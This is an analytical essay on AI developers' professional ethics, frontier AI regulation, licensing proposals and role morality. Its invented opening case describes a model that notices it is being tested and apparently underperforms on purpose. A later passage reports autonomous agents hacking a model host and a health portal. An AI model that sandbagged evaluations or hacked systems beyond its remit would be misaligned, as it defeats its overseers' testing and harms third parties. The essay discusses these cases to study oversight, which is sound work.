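# Professional Ethics of AI Developers and AI Regulation

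## The people, their duties and the rules that bind them

Professional ethics consists of the standards that members of an occupation hold one another to because of their work, beyond what binds everyone. For people who build artificial intelligence, the duties to others usually named include honest reporting of test results and care in releasing new models. Most of the discussion is about frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to turn some of these duties into regulation, meaning binding public rules with official enforcement: statutes, agency rules, and codes to which a statute gives legal effect. Doctors and lawyers are subject to both professional ethics and regulation. People disagree about whether AI developers should be too, or whether good enough regulation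 would make a professional ethics unnecessary.

### A test result four days before a launch

In an invented case, a safety researcher at a frontier lab runs the last tests on a model that goes on sale in four days. One test measures how well the model finds unknown flaws in software, since a model that is very good at this could help criminals attack a hospital or a power grid. The model scores below the threshold at which the lab adds stronger safeguards. But in three of the sixty runs, the model's written reasoning includes a remark that the task looks like a test, and the model stops early on a problem it solved the week before.

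This result may be due to chance or a fault in the testing software. The model may also perform worse when a task looks like a test, in which case the score understates what customers, including criminals, will be able to do with it. Finding out would take ten days. In this example, no statute, contract clause or company rule settles whether anyone must report such a result. The researcher can write it up and ask for a delay, mention it to her manager in passing, or leave it in the log files, where probably nobody else will look.

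Labs do face this kind of ambiguity. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the decision whether a model has reached a danger threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That policy is sensible where the science is uncertain, but it makes the decision depend heavily on which evidence is included, and the lab can consider the three odd runs only if the researcher reports them.

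She does not decide on the launch. In a frontier lab, researchers and engineers design and train the models, safety staff test them, executives decide on release, and a board oversees the executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. People nearer the top of this chain have more power over the launch but know less of the raw evidence, so the board member who could stop the release has most likely never heard of the three runs.

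### The layers of norm

Plenty of norms bear on the researcher, even though none settles her case.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can enforce it | What it gives the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures and agencies | Regulators, attorneys general, courts | Duties that fall mostly on the company |
| Contract | Employer and employee | Either party, in court | Limits on what she may tell outsiders |
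| Company policy | Management | Management, up to dismissal | A channel for raising concerns |
| Safety framework | The company, in public | Its own leadership and board; a regulator, where a statute requires the company to keep to it | Test thresholds and the safeguards that go with them |
| Professional code | A society of practitioners | The society, if it has an enforcement body, over its own members | General standards of competence and honesty |
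| General morality | Nobody in particular | Conscience and the criticism of others | Reasons not to deceive people or endanger them |

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. A professional code is a written statement of an occupation's standards, whether or not a body enforces it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a membership society, publishes one, but a lab can hire people who have never joined.

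The layers are less separate than they look in the table, because some norms fall between two of them. When OpenAI changed its corporate form, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from it, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Public officials negotiated this duty with a single firm, so it is not a statute, but management cannot simply drop it either.

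Norms also spread between companies and into law. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for the frontier AI laws of California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI now has two such frameworks. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of the new laws. Its older *Preparedness Framework*, according to OpenAI (2026), includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

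That surplus is a form of self-regulation, in which an industry or profession makes and enforces rules over its own members. It is not professional ethics in the sense defined above, because a company wrote it for its own staff and can rewrite it. Anthropic brought four versions of its policy into effect between February and May 2026. Bakiner (2022), in *Regulation and Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, writes that companies usually regulate themselves to hold off government regulation, to protect their reputation, and to answer criticism once something has gone wrong. Bakiner judged in-house regulation necessary but insufficient, though the evidence predates the frontier laws and comes largely from disputes at companies such as Google and Facebook. Still, staff cannot rely on a standard against their employer when the employer can withdraw it.

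### Three views of what regulation leaves over

On the *full-capture view*, good enough regulation could state and enforce every duty that AI developers have as developers. The researcher's case would then show only a gap in the rules. An agency with technical staff could require labs to log every run and to report any in which a model's reasoning refers to a test. Recent history gives the view some support. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the state's catastrophic-risk standard gives judges and officials a duty of care against which to measure a company's conduct, where previously they had only general arguments about safety. It also argues that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. Legislators could perhaps do the same with other voluntary practices.

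The full-capture view concerns what regulation could achieve, so gaps in today's statutes do not refute it. An opponent needs to identify a duty that even well-drafted and well-funded rules would miss. The speed of change in AI is one reason to expect such duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes AI as changing faster than prescriptive rules can track, so it favours mandatory transparency as the starting point. If that is right, researchers will be looking at a new warning sign by the time legislators have required reports of the previous one.

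A defender of full capture can answer that the statute could set a broad standard of due care, rather than a detailed rule, and leave courts to work out what it requires. The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes close to this language. It says that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This could be read as the beginning of a legal standard or, just as easily, as an admission that the statute relies on something it does not supply.

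On the *distinct-domain view*, AI developers have some professional duties that regulation cannot replace. The researcher ought to treat a strange result as a competent and honest evaluator would, and her fellow evaluators could rightly hold her to that whatever the statute required. This would be a role duty, which a person has because of their position and not simply as a human being.

Defenders of the *ordinary-morality view* agree that regulation leaves something out, but they hold that the missing part is general morality applied to a job, with nothing specially professional about it. One should not mislead people about serious dangers or expose strangers to grave risks without warning. On this view, those two principles already give the researcher strong reason to speak up, even without a code for AI evaluators.

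The distinct-domain and ordinary-morality views would often give the researcher the same advice, but they disagree about whether she owes more than someone without her role. Suppose a contractor who repairs the office network happens to see the log and understands it. On the ordinary-morality view, he has much the same duty as the researcher, because he knows the same thing and can warn the same people. A defender of the distinct-domain view will say that she owes more, because she should have looked for such runs in the first place, kept a record of her doubts, and refused to sign off a score she did not trust.

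The obvious reply is that she took the job, her colleagues and the public rely on her to do it, and keeping promises and honouring reliance are ordinary moral duties. The disagreement is then about whether a role adds anything to the duties that come from promises and reliance.

Real protests are hard to classify under this scheme. Bakiner recounts that in 2018 Google announced it would not renew Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, after employees wrote to the chief executive warning against the weaponisation of AI. The employees may have objected as engineers responsible for what they build or as citizens who would have objected whoever built it, and people of both kinds could have signed the same letter.

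### What "captured by regulation" can mean

People who disagree about whether regulation can capture a duty sometimes mean different things by "capture". The word has at least three senses, which concern the duty's content, its enforcement and the motive for obeying it.

Regulation captures the content of a duty if legislators can write down what the duty requires, as New York's did for incident reports. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the official reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Most of that is easy to fill in, but giving the reasons requires a judgment about what sort of event it was. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* presents the same difficulty. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable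 and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The number is exact, but a researcher would still have to judge whether a risk is foreseeable and material.

Regulation can enforce a duty if officials can detect and punish breaches. Two shortfalls that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, after its first year under a safety framework, show that some breaches are much harder to detect than others. The company had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It had also run some evaluations without basic elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance, such as letting it try a task many times and keeping the best answer. An inspector could have caught the late round by checking the dates, but could have recognized the weak testing only by knowing how the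 team obtained its scores. Anthropic judged that both shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it may well be right, but outsiders learned of them because the company chose to publish them. In the invented case, too, an official would first have to know that the three runs exist.

The third sense concerns *motive*. Regulation captures a duty in this sense if a person who obeys the rule only because they fear punishment has completely fulfilled the duty. Someone who pays their income tax only because they fear prosecution, for example, has fulfilled the duty to pay it. But many people would say that someone who apologizes only because they are forced to still owes an apology.

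It is not obvious whether a researcher's duty is only to act in certain ways or also to care about the people at risk. If her duty is to file a form, fear of a penalty is enough. If it is to search hard for evidence that her employer's product is dangerous, fear may work badly, because a frightened person has reason to search only as much as she must to avoid the penalty. Even if frightened researchers tested models as thoroughly as anyone else, concern for the people at risk could still be part of what they owe.

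The duty of OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions can be stated in one sentence, but it is hard to enforce because an attorney general would have to show what a director had privately considered. The agreement, as Not For Private Gain describes it, covers what directors consider but not why, so a director who ignores the share price only out of fear of a lawsuit seems to comply fully.

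*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. Legislators left much of the content of the rules to the labs and gave the state part of the enforcement.

The three views also fare differently. The full-capture view, as defined, is about content and enforcement, so its defenders can grant that fear makes for poor researchers without weakening their position, unless they hold a bolder version on which obedience from fear is always enough. A defender of the distinct-domain view could concede every point about drafting and policing and argue from motive alone. That position is coherent, but it needs an argument that the right motive is part of the duty, rather than only something we hope to find in people who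 do the duty. Such an argument would still leave open whether that motive is specific to professionals or one that any decent person would have.

### The law in early December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A Code of Practice accompanies these duties.

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*), and it has been in force since January 2026 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). In September 2026 he signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

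New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened its registration portal for developers, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its framework and audit duties begin a year later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus.

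Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and states were still acting in its absence on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The main federal bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither it nor its companion bills on other AI topics had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame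 and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

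## What a profession is, and whether AI development should become one

Many occupations have written standards but are not considered professions. If AI developers owe specifically professional duties, something else must set a profession apart from other skilled work. Davis (2002), in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, distinguishes sociological from philosophical definitions of a profession, and AI development fits one much better than the other.

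### Two accounts of a profession

Sociologists have usually started with occupations that everyone calls professions, above all medicine and law, and listed what their members have in common. Typical features are long training in expert knowledge, a licence, high income and standing, a code of ethics and considerable self-government. Writers in this tradition disagree about which feature matters most. The sociologist Eliot Freidson chose workers' control of their own work. His *Professionalism* (2001) contrasts professions, where specialised workers control the work, with free markets, where consumers do, and bureaucracies, where managers do.

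Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, considered abstract knowledge the most important feature of a profession. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his remark that any occupation can obtain a licence, as beauticians have, or write an ethics code, as estate agents have. For Abbott, the members of a profession have knowledge abstract enough to let them redefine their problems, defend them against rivals and take over new ones, so professions compete for work. A review of his 1988 book, *The system of professions*, mentions psychotherapists, who took over some of the clergy's work.

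Michael Davis, a philosopher who has written about engineers for decades, sought necessary and sufficient conditions for being a profession. On his account, people in the same occupation form a profession when they organise voluntarily to earn their living by openly serving a moral ideal. They must serve it by morally permissible means and hold themselves to a higher standard than law, the market and ordinary morality require.

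A moral ideal here is a state of affairs that every rational person can recognise as good. For physicians the ideal is health, and for accountants it is useful, accurate financial information. Members serve the ideal openly because they get work by declaring their profession, and clients and employers rely on that declaration. Davis considers it a kind of cheating for a member to take the work and then do less than the shared standards require. Under this definition, a single conscientious person can't be a profession, and torturers can't form one however well they organise.

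Davis's definition of a profession does not require a licence, so an occupation can become one without legislation. He counts American chemists as a profession because their code requires more of them than the law or the market does, including work that is "thorough, accurate, and unbiased". Business managers probably qualify on the sociological account because of their income, education and status, but those would not be enough on Davis's.

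### The Challenger launch and the case for a code

"Thinking Like an Engineer" (Davis, 1991) explains what a code of ethics is for, using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as its central example. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) makes much the same argument at greater length for students.

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously recommended against launching the next morning. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them. The temperature at lift-off would be close to freezing. The O-rings that sealed the joints between the booster segments had eroded on earlier flights, most of all on the coldest one. The engineers had little test data below 40°F (about 4°C), so they had to extrapolate.

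The Space Center would not launch without Thiokol's approval, and it pressed the company to reconsider. Lund repeated his objections. Then his boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind and Thiokol approved the launch. An O-ring failed, and all seven people aboard died. The engineers whom management overrode included Roger Boisjoly, whom Hoke (2012) describes as best known for advising a delay.

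Saying what Lund did wrong is harder than it looks. He weighed a risk to other people against his own job, his colleagues' jobs and his company's future, which ordinary morality often permits. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that nobody blames a parent for driving a child to school, although the extra car slightly raises the chance that someone will die on the road. The comparison may not extend to a known defect that endangered seven astronauts. But if Lund failed specifically as an engineer, explaining how requires a standard for engineers.

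Davis finds that standard in what he calls a convention between professionals. Without one, an engineer who objects to a dangerous design can object only as a private person. Her employer can replace her with an engineer who will not object, and may come to see her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make errors. Every engineer is then under pressure to keep quiet, including those who would much prefer that nobody had to. The code is meant to protect engineers from this pressure. If engineers in general put public safety first, the employer gains little by replacing one of them with another. Each engineer therefore has a reason to want the others to keep to the code, so none can fairly claim an exception for himself by citing his job or his firm's contracts.

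An example with invented numbers shows how this works. An employer asks two engineers, Ada and Ben, to approve an unsafe design. Keeping a job is worth 3 points. If one approves and the other refuses, the one who approved wins a promotion worth 3 more points and the one who refused is fired. If either approves, the product ships, and each of them loses 2 points for guilt and the danger to people they care about. Ada's total comes first in each cell.

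| Invented payoffs | Ben refuses | Ben approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada refuses** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Ada approves** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

Ada does better by approving, whether or not Ben does. If he refuses, she gets 4 points instead of 3, and if he approves, she gets 1 instead of −2. The same is true for Ben. So they both approve and get 1 point each, though both would rather have refused together and gotten 3 each.

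Now suppose Ada and Ben belong to a profession, and an engineer who approves loses respect and help from colleagues worth 2 points. Approving alone is then worth 2, and approving together is worth −1. If Ada expects Ben to refuse, she does better to refuse too (3 rather than 2). If she expects him to approve, she does better to approve (−1 rather than −2). She should therefore refuse only if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to refuse.

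So a code enforced only by disapproval depends on what members expect of each other. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept this, writing that if engineers did not generally act as the code requires, it would be a dead letter and Lund would have had no professional reason to follow it. They take the engineers' unanimous recommendation as evidence that engineers did generally follow the code. That evidence is weak, because people with no professional code might have recommended the same with seven lives at stake.

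If the penalty for approving were more than 3 points, Ada should refuse whatever she expected Ben to do. A licensing board might be able to impose a penalty that large, but only if it found out that she had approved. If her licence were worth 10 points to her and she had a one-in-five chance of losing it, the expected penalty would be 2 points, the same as the penalty from her colleagues' disapproval.

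Engineers have mostly faced the lighter kind of sanction. Luegenbiehl and Davis report that engineering societies generally do not enforce their codes and that most American engineers hold no licence. The codes have also changed a great deal. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told members to treat the client's or employer's interest as their first professional obligation. Engineers adopted the rule that public safety is "paramount" only later. Some early codes permitted payments that others forbade. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's later book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, objects that judging engineering largely by such codes leads to conflicting results.

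Even the codes of the 1980s did not clearly settle Lund's case. They protected "the public", and it was unclear whether that included the astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client. Davis argued in 1991 that the public includes anyone whose lack of information, training or time leaves them at the mercy of what engineers do. That covers the astronauts, who did not know about the argument the night before the launch. This reading is sensible, but Lund would have had to work it out himself that night.

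### How AI development measures up

AI developers have most of the traits on the sociological list. They have expert knowledge, and the best of them have high pay and status. They also pass Abbott's test easily, since they can enter other occupations' territory by applying the same abstract methods to translation, medical diagnosis or programming. They lack a licence and a governing body. They also don't clearly have the control over their own work that Freidson describes. A sought-after researcher can choose her projects and her employer, but at a frontier lab executives decide whether a model goes on sale.

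Under Davis's definition, AI development mainly lacks organisation. Many developers want to benefit humanity, and some labs have written that aim into their missions. But a company's mission binds its staff only while they work there, and colleagues at other labs cannot know what to expect from a developer whose hopes are private. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a code of ethics, but it covers computing in general, and it is hard to argue that AI developers have organised around it.

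The people who build a frontier model include mathematicians, software engineers, data specialists and testers, so it isn't clear that they share an occupation. Davis's account offers a way round this problem because it allows several professions to share one occupation. His example is physicians and osteopaths, who both practise medical healing but have somewhat different standards and ideals. The people who test models for dangerous capabilities could therefore organise without waiting for everyone who writes training code. Their ideal would be to give anyone who has to rely on a model accurate knowledge of what it can do, which is close to the accountants' ideal.

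By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, and many of their lists resembled the principles of medical ethics. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argues in a well-known, pessimistic paper, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), that the resemblance is misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: common aims backed by fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Some of these gaps have changed more than others since then.

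A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. Doctors owe such duties to patients, and the patient's health gives the occupation a common aim. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and Mittelstadt describes them as working for companies whose main duties are to shareholders. That is still broadly true. The concession requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions is a partial exception, but it covers only one company's directors. The lack of a patient may matter less than Mittelstadt suggests, though. A bridge engineer's client is usually a city or a contractor rather than the people who drive across, yet engineers adopted codes that put the public first. Engineering is the closer comparison for AI, and it suggests that an occupation can choose a common aim.

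Medicine's norms developed over centuries and often changed after terrible failures. Mittelstadt cites the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978, which followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. He found no comparable turning points in AI. The summer of 2026 may be one. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, recounts how autonomous OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reportedly breached an Australian government health portal. Whether developers now write their own norms depends partly on who would write them. Mittelstadt judged the codes of two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE, to be short and theoretical, with little practical advice, and no other society speaks for frontier developers.

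Mittelstadt's claim that AI development lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice has aged the most. In 2019 the techniques for building values into software came mainly from universities, and companies had little reason to adopt them. The labs' safety frameworks are now a method for turning a principle such as "don't release something catastrophic" into daily work. But the method is not yet proven, because nobody has shown that the tests reliably detect what they are meant to detect. Anthropic's lapses in elicitation show how easily an evaluation that looks careful can fall short. The frameworks also do little to address fairness or dignity, the kind of principle Mittelstadt mostly had in mind.

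Accountability has grown since 2019, when few laws applied specifically to AI development, but newer laws on frontier AI place duties mostly on companies. An evaluator who signs off on careless work may lose her job, but no professional body can stop her from doing the same work at another lab the following month. Mittelstadt's contrast with medicine, where a doctor can lose the right to practise, still holds on this point.

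### Proposals to license AI engineers

Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps beginning with facial recognition for the police. Other writers have worked out what a licence might involve, and they differ most on who would need one.

*The social dilemma in AI development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a developer in the same position as Ada and Ben. She discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it would make the tool perform worse. If she complains, managers may ignore her or threaten to replace her. The paper calls this a social dilemma because society would do best if every developer refused, but each developer has too much to lose by refusing. It adds that companies face a similar dilemma, since a firm that slows down alone may lose its market.

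Strümke and colleagues propose to solve this by copying medicine. Everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI would need a licence, and national associations would keep registers of developers and write the code of ethics. A developer could lose the licence for serious breaches. An employer would then have little reason to replace an objector, because the next licensed developer would have to object as well. This is Davis's argument with the heavier penalty of losing a licence added. It depends on medicine's codes protecting doctors who refuse, but Strümke and colleagues concede in a footnote that the protection is imperfect, and they cite no figures on how often it works.

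Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the fullest case for licensing in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023). The paper proposes accredited degrees, mandatory licences, and independent bodies that would write codes of conduct and discipline members. Courts would also hear malpractice claims against individual engineers and judge them by the profession's customary standards, so a bad outcome alone would not prove negligence. Other engineers would testify about those standards. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and to become more cautious as a result.

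*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. It opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic to help with diagnosis and to predict how the virus would spread. Researchers later found basic errors in the tools' training and testing and judged none of them ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some. Sharma considers this a failure of both engineering and ethics, because the developers made these errors and then sold the tools to desperate buyers.

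Sharma repeated the proposal when Gosier interviewed her in October 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents. In 2023 she had listed a licensing statute as the first step, but now she said that professionalisation was "not a quick fix, like passing a law", and that engineers must first be able to meet, share information and build common skills. She also stressed that members could object to an order on professional grounds without having to resign. Her later position is closer to Davis's view that the practice comes first and any legal privileges follow.

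*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes licensing far fewer people. Most developers would need no licence, but the law would require a qualified "AI Architect" to sign off certain systems at set points in their development and use. Her statutory duties would override her duties as an employee, and her employer could not lawfully dismiss her for carrying them out. She would carry insurance against negligence claims and could lose the right to practise. The closest existing model is the in-house solicitor, who works for one company but has duties that override its wishes.

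The paper also includes a small survey of Ireland's regulated professions. Of the 229 in the European Commission's database, 69 require professional indemnity insurance, and all 69 involve work that affects health, safety or rights. AI affects all three, so AI development is a natural candidate for the list, but the survey doesn't show whether regulating those 69 professions made anyone safer.

These schemes are hard to place among the three views of what regulation leaves uncovered. A defender of full capture could call them regulation, since a statute would create the licence and courts would enforce it. Strümke and colleagues argue that legislation would only set the conditions and that the profession would write the standards. If that is right, lawmakers who adopted such a scheme would be conceding that they could not write the standards themselves. The full-capture view would then hold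 only if rules written by a profession count as regulation whenever a statute gives them force.

### Objections, and the record of earlier licences

One objection is that AI has no settled body of knowledge for a board to examine. Software engineers had this argument too. After Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, the ACM's council opposed such licences as premature and unlikely to do much for the quality of software. In 2000 the ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, which had been developing software engineering as a profession.

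The council that writes American engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after April 2019, having reported only 81 candidates in five sittings. Nearly all software engineers could work without the licence, so few had any reason to sit the exam. The low turnout is therefore better evidence about voluntary licences than about compulsory ones. NiFhaolain and colleagues note that every Canadian province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", but that regulators have struggled to control the work because it overlaps so much with ordinary software development. A board for AI engineers would face the same difficulty.

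Sharma replied in 2023 that standards can be useful without being complete, since medicine is partly an art and a profession can begin by prohibiting the worst practices. This argument is convincing for the pandemic tools, because their developers made mistakes that competent people already knew how to avoid. It is less convincing for frontier AI. An examiner can check that a candidate understands statistics and keeps proper logs. But specialists disagree about what to conclude when a model seems to detect that it is being tested, and an exam written this year may be out of date by next year.

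People also worry that insiders would run the profession for their own benefit. This has happened before. Luegenbiehl and Davis mention that early engineering codes prohibited engineers from supplanting one another, a rule that did not benefit the public. Economists have found similar problems with licences in general. *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, a 2015 White House review of the research, found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12.

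There are exceptions. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) found that maternal mortality fell by several per cent where American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Midwives then varied widely in basic competence, and some errors killed people, so one would expect a licence to help. The pandemic tools fit those conditions better than frontier labs do, since most of the labs' staff are already very skilled.

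Most of the research also concerns what paying customers get. Sharma's case rests largely on harm to everyone else. When a bridge that a city commissioned collapses, for example, the people on it suffer. Preventing such harm might justify higher prices. The more serious danger is that the labs would control the standards. Strümke and colleagues warn that large technology companies could "support" the organisations that write the codes and so influence their content. Sharma argues that licensing individuals is safer than licensing companies, because engineers could take their credentials to a new firm. But she also observes that only a handful of companies can afford to develop advanced AI. A licensed engineer who leaves one of them would still need an enormous amount of computing power. And while the field is so small, many of the people qualified to sit on a licensing board will work for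 the labs it is supposed to restrain.

Licensed engineers, or the work itself, could also move abroad. In the table's example, Ben might live in a country with no professional code, and then the only effect of Ada's refusal is that she loses the job. Sharma acknowledged a version of this problem in 2026, when she said that American labs would not accept a slowdown in AI development unless competitor countries did too, since comparable models were coming out of China. A profession that put safety above speed would meet the same resistance.

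NiFhaolain and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that the EU's AI Act could be used to introduce their architect. If the law required a qualified architect's signature on any system sold in Europe, the engineers' location would matter less, and foreign labs that wanted European customers would have a reason to employ architects. The requirement would not affect a model that a lab uses only internally, or one that a government builds for itself.

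The last objection is that engineers lack the power that matters. Mittelstadt warns that a focus on professional ethics directs attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical organisations and business models. He writes that developers will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them. Sharma answers with the example of a hospital, where the board sets the budget but can't make a cut that would force doctors to commit malpractice. A licensed engineer could likewise refuse to commit malpractice, and a company that overruled her would expose itself to lawsuits. Her refusal would not settle what the executives should be held accountable for.

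The Challenger case is a hard test for that reply. Thiokol's engineering side already had something close to a veto. The Space Center would not launch without the company's approval, and Kilminster, the manager who was ready to sign, would do so only if Lund agreed. Lund, who was both an engineer and a senior executive, still gave way. A rule against dismissing him might have helped, but it would not have dealt with the other threat. In a speech that Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine for Mason, he warns that the Space Center would start looking for a more agreeable supplier if Thiokol blocked the launch.

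The case for licensing only the people who sign off high-risk systems is therefore stronger than the case for licensing all AI engineers. A narrow licence avoids most of the difficulty of defining who counts as an AI engineer, and it gives a named person the legal right to refuse. But an architect whose own job is safe may still fear that her refusal will send customers to another lab and put her colleagues out of work. She can resist that pressure more easily if she expects the other lab's architect to refuse too, which requires shared standards and some experience of seeing each other keep them.

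## Whether a role creates duties of its own

A code of ethics can list duties that members of a profession already have, or it can give them new ones. Whether a code for AI evaluators would create new duties depends on whether professional duties differ in kind from the duties everyone has. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly with lawyers and doctors in mind.

### The separatist thesis

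In 1986 the philosopher Alan Gewirth examined what he called the separatist thesis, which holds that professionals, because of their expertise and the roles that go with it, have "rights and duties that are unique to themselves", and that these may be contrary to the rest of morality. The claim that professionals have special rights and duties is fairly uncontroversial, since everyone agrees that a surgeon may cut people open and that a lawyer must keep her client's secrets. It is more controversial to claim that these may conflict with the rest of morality, because this implies that a professional may infringe another person's moral rights if the role requires it.

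Gewirth rejected the thesis, although he accepted that professionals may sometimes infringe rights. His argument, as von Eschenbach (2023) reconstructs it in *Virtuous Leadership and the Separatist Thesis*, starts from the freedom and well-being that people need in order to act at all. Everyone has an equal right to both. The rules of an institution may permit someone to infringe that right, as when a judge sends a defendant to prison, but only if the people subject to the institution have freely consented to it or its rules protect the well-being of all of them. The institution must also respect the same rights in how it operates. A profession is a kind of institution, so on Gewirth's account the judge's permission to infringe rights depends on general morality.

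Benjamin Freedman argued in 1978 that professionals rank values differently from the outset. A doctor must keep a patient's illness secret, for example, but need not always do so if she learns of a stranger's illness outside her work. Gewirth's view can easily explain this example, because patients confide in doctors on the understanding that doctors keep secrets. Von Eschenbach therefore offers a harder case, in which an American soldier in Afghanistan in 2005 could either kill two goat herders or let them go, knowing that they would report his squad's position. He thinks it at least plausible that a soldier's professional morality might permit the killing, and he considers this strong evidence for taking the separatist thesis seriously. But anyone who rejects the thesis will say that killing the herders would be wrong, so the case can't settle whether the thesis is true.

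Many writers hold views closer to Gewirth's. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, describe as prevalent the view that any professional ethic must give way to general ethics when the two conflict. Newham (2023), in *Professional morality is applied morality*, goes further and poses a dilemma. If professional duties rest on morality, there is no separate professional morality. There is also none if they rest on the practice of a profession, presumably because the customs of a trade are not moral duties.

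The reasoning in the first half of the dilemma is hasty. Parents' duty to feed their own children may well rest on general morality, but it falls on them and not on the neighbours. A role could likewise create duties for the people who hold it without overriding general morality.

### Roles that permit and roles that demand

Most of the literature on role morality, the norms that apply to people because of a position they hold, is about permissions. Richard Wasserstrom's 1975 article on lawyers, which shaped the debate, said that a role often makes it appropriate to put aside moral considerations that would otherwise be relevant or even decisive. His main example, as Wu (2025) recounts in *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers*, is the criminal defence lawyer, who must do her best for a client whether or not she believes he is innocent. Wasserstrom worried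 that lawyers who get used to putting such considerations aside live in a simplified moral world.

Later writers tried to limit such permissions. Alan Goldman, in *The Moral Foundations of Professional Ethics* (1980), accepted a strong permission for judges, because a legal system cannot work if each judge sets aside the laws he dislikes, but denied it to most other professionals. David Luban, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), argued that a lawyer's role excuses an act only if the act follows from a duty of the role, the adversary system needs the role, and the system does enough good to be worth defending. Luban thought the system met this last condition when a lone defendant faced the state, but much less often in civil disputes.

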